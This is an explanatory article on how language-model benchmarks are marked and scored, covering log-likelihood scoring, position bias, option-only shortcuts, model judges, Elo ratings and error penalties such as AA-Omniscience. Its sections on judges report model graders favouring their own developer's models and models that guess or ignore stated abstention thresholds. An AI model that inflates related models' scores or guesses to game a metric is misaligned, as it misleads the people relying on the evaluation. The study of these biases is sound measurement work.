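Lambert calls log-likelihood scoring the standard for models still in pretraining, and says that evaluations of finished models generally moved to written answers around 2024. Two papers from 2026 fit this account. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, on training one model from another's outputs, scores 15 multiple-choice benchmarks by log-likelihood, and on four of them divides the score by the answer's length in characters. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* averages log-likelihood per token for story endings, divides it by the answer's length in bytes on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and compares the log-likelihoods of the answer letters on OpenBookQA.

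*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes how probabilities can also show progress early in training. If the correct option's share of the probability rises from 0.15 to 0.28 while a wrong option stays at 0.30, accuracy on that question is zero both times, but the rising share shows that the model is improving.

Some benchmarks still mix the two methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, scores open models by log-likelihood and closed models by their written answers, because the closed models' probabilities aren't available. A gap between an open and a closed model on such a benchmark may be partly due to the method, as the LLaMA case showed.

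### What guessing contributes

Whichever way the harness reads the answer, a model can be right by luck. Suppose it can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random among n options on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n, which gives k = (accuracy − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

Correcting accuracy for chance gives k, an estimate of the share of questions a model can answer. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a k of 20% with two options, 47% with four and 56% with ten. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) uses this correction to put questions with two and three options on one scale. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so k overstates the share of questions it can answer. The correction also does not reduce the incentive to guess, which would require a scoring rule that penalises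 wrong answers.

MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, gives most questions ten options, which lowers the score expected from random guessing to about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options.

### The order of the options

Models also tend to favour certain letters or positions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU four times per model, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. When the small Qwen3-1.7B answered directly, its scores for the best and worst positions were 15.3 points apart. With five worked examples, the gap grew to 56.9 points, possibly because the examples themselves favoured some letters. The gap was 8.1 points for the far larger DeepSeek-V4 without examples, and 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

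Asking for step-by-step working cut the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but made no difference for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to the bias, but their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which already had little bias without it. The gap is larger outside English. With the step-by-step prompt but no extended reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese.

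These gaps overstate the effect on an ordinary score. MMLU spreads its correct answers fairly evenly over the letters, so a model that favours A gains when the answer is A but loses part of that gain when the answer is D. The bias matters more in close comparisons and on tests where some letters are correct more often than others.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, split a single measure of bias into two factors, the flip rate and the positional skew. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under each letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice of option changes. The positional skew is how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the letters, measured as a standard deviation. Their product is exactly the unevenness over all answers, because when the model chooses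 the same option every time, it chooses each letter once. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.10 therefore has the same overall figure, 0.04, as one with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.40. The first model changes its choice more often, while the second heavily favours one letter on the few questions where its choice changes.

Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the answers of more accurate models flipped much less often. Flips were concentrated among questions where the top two options had similar probabilities.

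The distinction affects which remedy to choose. One method estimates how much the model favours each letter and divides that preference out. This reduces the skew but has little effect on the flips. Another method presents each question with its options in the given order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. This removes about a third of the flips, though in some of those cases the answer becomes the same wrong option every time. Both methods roughly halve the effect of the correct answer's position on accuracy, and the second leaves fewer reversals in the ranking of models.

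### Options that give the answer away

A model may be able to find the correct option without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's training set where one existed and half of the test set otherwise, then tested the model on items it hadn't been trained on.

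| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Attempts to fix these problems have often failed. In the first version of TruthfulQA, the right answer was frequently the odd one out among four, so its designers cut the options to two, but the trained model still scored 83%. Other researchers selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to reduce such problems. The machine-written wrong options in MMLU-Pro apparently have a recognisable style, since the margin over chance is more than twice as large there as on MMLU.

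The table shows that the clues exist, but not that models use them in a normal test. Without special training, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that is also given the question may not need the clues.

Stronger models can pick the right answer from the options alone more often than chance, without being trained to. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from the examination for Ukrainian appeal court judges. With the question hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 38.3% of the time. Each question was tried eight times with the options reshuffled, and Haiku was right every time on 1,419 questions, where chance would predict fewer than one. Removing the questions one model can answer this way evidently doesn't stop a better model from doing the same. After Ovcharov removed every question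 Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% with the question still hidden.

Position bias can also lift a model's score above chance when the questions are removed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, but it chose A 92% of the time, and A is the most common correct answer in this exam. Ovcharov controlled for this by placing the correct answer under each letter in turn and averaging the scores, so that a model with a fixed preference for one letter scores 25%. Of 18 models, four still scored well above chance, led by GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other 14 were within about three points of chance.

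Some of this takes knowledge of the subject, so it would be too harsh to call it all cheating. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the Ukrainian civil code, so picking it takes some legal knowledge, though not the ability to apply the law to a question. Options that only refer back to the question, such as "i and iii", give a model nothing to recognise, and models scored at chance on a Swiss law benchmark that uses such options.

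### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which leaves out the options. The model gets only the question and writes a free response. A second model then gets the question, the response and the reference answer, and checks whether the response matches the reference answer.

The test of the method used the hardest problems in MATH, where software can check a written answer reliably. Scott's π measured how well each way of marking agreed with that check, question by question. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

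| Way of marking | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Completion form, by log-likelihood | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the reference answer | 0.98 |

In about 85% of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer without seeing the options. Software can't check free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions, so people marked 800 responses from four models. Recent models used as matchers, which judge whether a response matches the reference answer, agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other.

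Without options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested scored 60%. Rankings also changed, with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rising and some open models with good multiple-choice scores dropping. Evaluating 17 models cost no more than it did with multiple choice, even with the extra model, because models wrote longer responses when they had options. They tended to solve the problem first, then go back over the options if their answer wasn't among them.

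Recognising an answer and producing one are different tasks, and π here measures how well the first stands in for the second, so the low figure for multiple choice doesn't mean that it marks badly. For a chatbot, producing answers is usually what matters. Answer matching also has limits. Many questions make sense only with their options ("which of the following…"), and others have several good answers. Only 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 493 from MMLU-Pro passed the filter for a specific question with a unique answer, and the remaining set was skewed towards science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague response or several answers at once.

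Leading comparisons have since moved away from multiple choice. None of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses it. In one, HLE-Diamond, models write open answers to 1,000 questions and another model checks each against the reference, much as in answer matching. Artificial Analysis still runs two multiple-choice tests outside the index and extracts the answer letters with regular expressions. It uses one of these, Global-MMLU-Lite, to score models in 16 languages, so the order of the answer options could still affect results outside English, at least for models without extended reasoning.

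## How free-form answers are marked

When a benchmark has no answer options, the response may be a phrase, an equation, a program or a report. The grader that decides whether it is right can be a string comparison, a program, another model or a person. Simple graders are easy to run and consistent, but they reject correct answers written in a form their designers didn't expect. Human and model graders can handle more kinds of answer, but they have biases that a string comparison doesn't.

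### Strings and equations

An exact-match grader marks a model's answer correct only if its text is identical to the answer key. Most of the difficulty is in finding the answer within the response. For multiple-choice tests, Artificial Analysis first looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If that fails, it tries eight other patterns in turn, such as a letter in a box or a single letter at the end. It uses the last match because a model may correct its answer partway through.

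Exact match works for letters, names and whole numbers, but it would reject 0.5 when the key is 1/2. Mathematics graders therefore check whether the answer and the key are equal. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), software extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key as text. If the texts differ, a program called Math-Verify checks whether the expressions are mathematically equivalent.

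Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on problems from four mathematics collections. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder collection. They can reject a correct answer because it uses different units, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours", or because it is equivalent only in context, such as 0.5π for 90°. The programs rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers, so they can understate the gap between strong and weak models.

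One remedy is to send only the rejected answers to a language model for a second check. This raised the share of correct answers recognised by about three points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. Artificial Analysis reverses the order on AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test. A language model marks every answer first, then a numerical check passes any rejected answer that equals the key, but it can't fail an answer the model accepted.

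### Program tests

The harness marks code by running it with chosen inputs and checking the results. For a function that finds the median of a list, a test might supply 3, 1 and 2 and check that the result is 2. Any program that behaves correctly can pass, so the harness doesn't need a reference solution for comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model uses a computer's command line, a task counts as solved only if every test passes. The tests run in a separate environment from the one the model worked in.

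Programs can also mark work other than code. AutomationBench-AA gives models office tasks in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. A program then checks whether the model made the required changes and left everything else that mattered intact.

Tests can pass a wrong program if they never run the faulty part, and fail a correct one if they require a particular function name or error message. Time limits also cause marking errors. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the limit on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had been marked as failures.

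### Checking against a reference answer

For short answers in ordinary language, a second model can check whether the response means the same as a reference answer, as in the answer matching described above. On HLE-Diamond, the grader returns the final answer it found, an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict. Its prompt includes instructions not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

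Without a reference answer, the grader has to work out whether the response is correct, and it tends to be too lenient. When Chandak and colleagues had leading models judge answers to GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions this way, more than 80% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked correct.

Graders that are given a reference answer can be too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested model judges on 384 answers labelled by people, and the judges rejected 16% to 20% of the correct ones. A judge that gave a plain yes or no accepted 2.7% of the wrong ones. A more elaborate grader called FactForm rejected 8% of correct answers, but it accepted 7% of wrong ones and cost about four times as much per answer. Chandak and colleagues found near-human agreement on questions with one specific answer, and matching is probably harder when a correct answer can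 take many forms.

The grader's instructions determine which answers count as a match. For the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Artificial Analysis used a prompt from OpenAI under which "72" matches "72 degrees", but 3245/5 doesn't match 649. Although 3245/5 equals 649, the prompt allows only trivial simplifications.

Replacing the grader can change published scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Luna replaced three older models as the grader for three benchmarks in August 2026. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. Those figures also include the effect of updating another benchmark at the same time.

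### Marking with a rubric

A legal memo or a market analysis has no single correct answer, so testers write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the filing deadline" or "identifies the conflict between the two contracts". The grader receives the task, the response and usually one criterion at a time, and returns pass or fail. GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna grades each criterion separately, without access to the source document or the name of the model that wrote the answer.

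Researchers check such graders by having experts mark the same responses. They often report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, much like Scott's π:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 80% of criteria and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, found a κ of 0.59 between two human experts on 101 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as closely, at 0.60 and 0.61, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54.

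Graders agree more when they have fewer possible verdicts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers long research reports, compared model graders with human graders using macro F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to each kind of verdict and has a maximum of 1. Scores were 0.72 to 0.76 when the only verdicts were pass and fail, and about 0.2 lower when graders could also give partial credit. Part of that drop is expected, since a third verdict adds more ways to disagree.

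Models may also apply the same criterion more strictly than experts do. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts decided that a response failed a criterion. They agreed less often when the experts decided that it passed, possibly because the models were less willing to pass a response that only partly met the criterion.

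Model judges agree with people much less when the criteria are subjective. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five models rated each answer to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Model and model | Model and person | Person and person |
|---|---|---|---|
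| Task quality, with checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other when rating task quality, but only 58% as well when rating linguistic acceptability. The models agreed with each other on acceptability as much as people did, so a tester who checked only whether several models gave similar ratings would have missed their lower agreement with people. Making the rubric clearer may not help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased agreement among model judges but not their agreement with people.

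### FrontierCode: tests and a rubric together

Code can pass every test and still be unwelcome in a project, for instance because it ignores the project's conventions or changes unrelated files. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainers would merge a model's change, meaning accept it into the code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. The marking combines several kinds of check:

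- Ordinary tests check that the change works, and commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules.
- The model's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Where many solutions are valid, a language model adapts the reference tests to details such as the function names in the submission.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch unnecessary edits.
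- A language model reviews the code against written criteria for quality.

The maintainers marked some checks as blocking because they would refuse any change that failed them. A submission that fails a blocking check scores zero. Any other submission gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function called LOG_WARNING. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. A user would see the same text as with the maintainers' preferred version, but if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, a multi-line warning would be split between two places. The maintainers treated this as a blocking fault, although the code would have passed a test of the program's output.

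To find weak checks, each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and wrote an unusual but correct one to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier coding benchmark, which they describe in one place as a reduction in wrong solutions accepted and in another as a reduction in all marking errors.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the model should fix both. The best scores fell, and the gap between models grew:

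| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Stricter marking explains only part of this, because the tasks also became larger. The maintainers write the checks in advance and don't review each submission, so a score is an estimate of what they would accept. When Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, it uses GPT-6 Luna for the judging that requires a language model.

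### Comparing two answers

Some qualities, such as how professional a presentation looks, are hard to divide into criteria. A model or person can instead compare two responses to the same task and choose the better one or declare a tie. The result doesn't show whether either response is good enough to use.

Model judges' agreement with people again depends on the material. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, GPT-5 matched the majority preference of three experts 75.3% of the time, with a κ of 0.44. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on three collections of paired answers. The best κ was 0.51 on MT-Bench, which consists of chatbot replies, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

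Model judges also have biases that affect comparisons, and some of these affect rubric marking too.

A language model judging two answers may favour one because of its position. To measure this, researchers present each pair in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The preferred position also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times on only one.

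*Reliability without Validity* found less position bias in leading and reasoning models. It measured how far a judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%, and the gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen3 8B. This measure can miss verdicts that depend on the order, though. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first on 10% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 10% would score zero, yet the order would decide a fifth of its verdicts. Strong models can also struggle with long answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 reversed its verdict on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

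Some LLM judges prefer longer answers even when those answers are no better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for length in cheap models but none in leading ones.

A language model used as a judge may favour answers from its own developer's models. Those answers may really be better, so researchers test for bias by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of other judges on the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, judges ranked answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher on average than other judges did. In a related test, where each judge ranked its own answers, the gap was 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

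Pass-or-fail criteria don't remove this bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges gave related models credit they hadn't earned. The size of the effect varied greatly, and some Llama judges were harsher on their own family on a health benchmark. Matching answers against a reference leaves less room for preference, and Chandak and colleagues found no sign of family bias with this method.

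### The judges of AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, shows how testers try to limit these biases. It has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks and involving thousands of files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The model submits finished documents. Graders mark them against a pass-or-fail rubric, then compare them with other models' submissions on presentation and depth of analysis.

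Each kind of marking has a panel of three models from different developers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview mark answers against rubrics, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compare submissions. One judge from the panel gives each verdict, which costs about a third as much as asking all three. Balanced sampling gives the judges similar shares of the work.

Suppose every judge raises the pass rate of its own developer's models by six percentage points. If one judge does all the checks, its developer's models gain six points. If three judges from different developers each do about a third of the checks, the models from each of those developers gain about two points. Models from a fourth developer still gain nothing, so the panel reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it.

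The same judge marks a given rubric check for every model's submission. Otherwise, Gemini might mark one model's citations while Claude marked another's, and if Gemini were stricter, the models' results could differ even if their work was equally good.

Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs, has all three judges mark every criterion and averages their verdicts. Checks found that the judges had minimal bias towards models from their own family. However, a panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more judges moved the result towards the models' shared opinion rather than people's. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, a majority vote of three models agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the best single judge. The margin of error was too large to show that the vote was worse.

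### Turning comparisons into ratings

A leaderboard needs one number per model, but comparisons produce only wins, losses and ties. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

Leaderboards normally convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a rating R is 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. The formula then becomes

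P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has a rating of 1200 and B has 1000, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, A's expected win rate is 1 ÷ 1.316, or about 76%. A gap of 400 points gives about 91%, and equal ratings give 50%.

Software finds the ratings by choosing the values that make the observed results most likely, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose A wins 28 comparisons with B, loses 8 and ties 4. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives A 30 wins out of 40. The best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(30/10), or about 191 points. With many models, the software fits all the ratings together, so it can estimate the gap between two models that were never compared directly from their results against others. This assumes that one number can describe each model, which fails if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A,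 because no set of ratings can fit those results.

Only the gaps between ratings affect the predictions, so the tester has to set one model's rating by hand. AA-Briefcase gives GPT-5.5, run at medium effort, a rating of 1000. GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. A rating of 1500 therefore means something different on each test.

For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis first spreads comparisons evenly across models, tasks and judges, then mostly compares models with similar ratings, because a match that one side is almost certain to win adds little information. Artificial Analysis also labels the two answers A and B at random, so that a judge's preference for one position doesn't consistently help the same model.

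AA-Briefcase includes the rubric results in its rating by treating them as matches too. Software compares two submissions' rubric results directly, without a judge, and the combined rating covers the rubric, the analysis and the presentation. Both tests use an extension called Crowd-BT, which also estimates how reliable the judges are. Without this estimate, the gaps between models would look too small, because unreliable verdicts pull win rates towards 50%.

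Researchers can add other terms to the formula, such as the difference in length between two answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* warns that the comparisons alone may not be enough to separate bias from quality. If the better models also write longer answers, the same results could come from a judge that rewards quality or one that rewards length.

### Users' prompts and votes on LMArena

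LMArena, now called Arena, also fits ratings to pairwise comparisons, but visitors supply both the prompts and the votes. AA-Briefcase gives every model the same 91 tasks, and its judges follow written instructions. On Arena, one model may get more programming questions than another, and each visitor decides what makes an answer better. The mix of prompts and voters can also change over time, so a model's rating may change even if the model stays the same.

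Visitors bring new questions every day, including kinds a benchmark designer might not think of, and their votes directly record what they prefer. But visitors often ask about things they don't know, and someone who wants to understand a tax rule may be unable to tell which of two confident explanations is correct. An Arena rating is therefore better evidence of which replies people like than of which are accurate. A fixed set of tasks can include reference answers and expert criteria, though it covers only the situations its designers chose.

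## Scoring rules and what they reward

After the grader has marked every answer, a scoring rule turns the marks into points. Different rules can rank models differently from the same marks. The table shows results for two invented models on three tests: 100 factual questions that a model may decline to answer, two coding tasks with five attempts each, and two written reports with ten pass-or-fail criteria each.

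| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 14 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 42 |
| Successful attempts on coding tasks 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 |
| Criteria met on reports 1 and 2 | 9 and 9 | 10 and 6 |

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

On the factual questions, Model A leads Model B in accuracy by 50% to 44%. A wrong answer and an abstention, such as "I don't know", both earn zero, so Model A is not penalised for making 45 errors to Model B's 14.

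Model B could take the lead by guessing. If it answered the 42 questions it had declined and got one in six right, it would gain 7 right answers and reach 51%. It would also make 35 more errors, but these would not lower its accuracy score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini therefore scored higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. o4-mini had originally led because it was more willing to guess, not because it knew more.

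### How benchmarks may encourage hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations begin in the first stage of training, and that they persist through the later stages because of how benchmarks score answers.

Some facts in the pretraining text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Models rarely make spelling and grammar mistakes because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly.

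Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but scoring by accuracy discourages developers from doing this. An answer with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the coding benchmark SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a reply with factual errors.

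Developers compare training methods partly by their benchmark scores, so a method that replaces errors with abstentions can appear to make a model worse. The 2026 paper tested this with four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model kept its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This reduced errors for all four models, but it also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the same responses were scored with a one-point penalty per error, abstaining improved every model's average score, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.21.

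The experiment shows that accuracy can penalise a useful method, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from this incentive. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and accuracy was the usual headline measure throughout. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce errors, such as complaints from users.

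### Stating a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise errors and put the penalty in the prompt. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t, and the model receives

- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for abstaining
- −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

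This is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 an error loses 1 point, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and the model should give it. At t = 0.75 an error loses 3 points, so the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6, and the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2, so the model should still give it. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, a mistake that the 2026 paper corrects.)

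The invented models' totals on the 100 questions change as follows:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | **50** | 44 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | **30** | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −85 | **2** | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −355 | −82 | **0** |

Model A leads only when errors carry no penalty. At t = 0.9, both models score lower than a program that answers nothing. The scores in the table come from applying each rule to the same answers, but a model given the threshold in its prompt could abstain more as the threshold rose.

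The 2026 paper mostly uses an equivalent rule that gives t points for abstaining and nothing for an error. At t = 0.75, Model A would score 53.75 points, Model B would score 75.5, and a model that always abstains would score 75. The order is unchanged, but the gaps are a quarter of the size, which matters when comparing scores from benchmarks that use different versions of the rule.

Exams for people have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal is new in stating the rule in every prompt and adding it to the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, instead of building separate hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that without a stated threshold, no single model can be best for everyone, because higher penalties favour more cautious models. With the threshold in the prompt, one model could in principle do well at every penalty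 level.

### Objections to stated thresholds

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be before answering, so a test that does so may not reflect ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues accept. A tester can instead penalise errors without saying so, as *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does for products that look up documents before answering. Each error loses 4 points, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. This measures how cautious a product is by default, which is what a buyer needs to know, but the result depends on a penalty that the product's developer could not take into account.

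The right penalty also varies with the question. A false answer about a lift's maximum load can do more harm than a wrong guess at an acronym, and a single penalty can't reflect both. Stating the penalty at least makes clear what the model should have done, and testing at several thresholds avoids relying on one arbitrary choice.

The objection that models may not follow the threshold is harder to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (three to eight billion parameters) on short-answer questions. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, the opposite of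 what the rule requires. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence in the answer stays the same.

The models' poor sense of their own confidence can't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon told each model the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. The models only had to compare the probability with the threshold, yet the threshold still made almost no difference to their choices.

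Leading models respond better to a stated threshold. The four in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, without the method of comparing two answers, they all scored below zero, which is less than they would have earned by abstaining every time. A low score under a stated threshold can therefore occur because the model lacks knowledge, misjudges its confidence or ignores the instruction. Moon recommends that testers report how often a model abstains, which questions it answers and whether its decisions change with the threshold, since a high abstention rate alone could be a reaction to the wording.

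Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no room for a hedged answer such as "probably in autumn" to a question about a date. A benchmark can instead have the model state its confidence as a number q from 0 to 1, and score that too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this in training by subtracting a Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer. The Brier score is (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, and lower is better. A model that states 90% confidence gets 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The expected Brier score is lowest when q equals the true probability of being right, so a model can't improve it by exaggerating its confidence. Benchmarks still need to measure accuracy as well, because a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score.

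### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, is a prominent benchmark that penalises errors. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no tools. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong, but gives no confidence threshold.

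A grader puts each answer into one of four groups. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers and a abstentions, the original index and the hallucination rate are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

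hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

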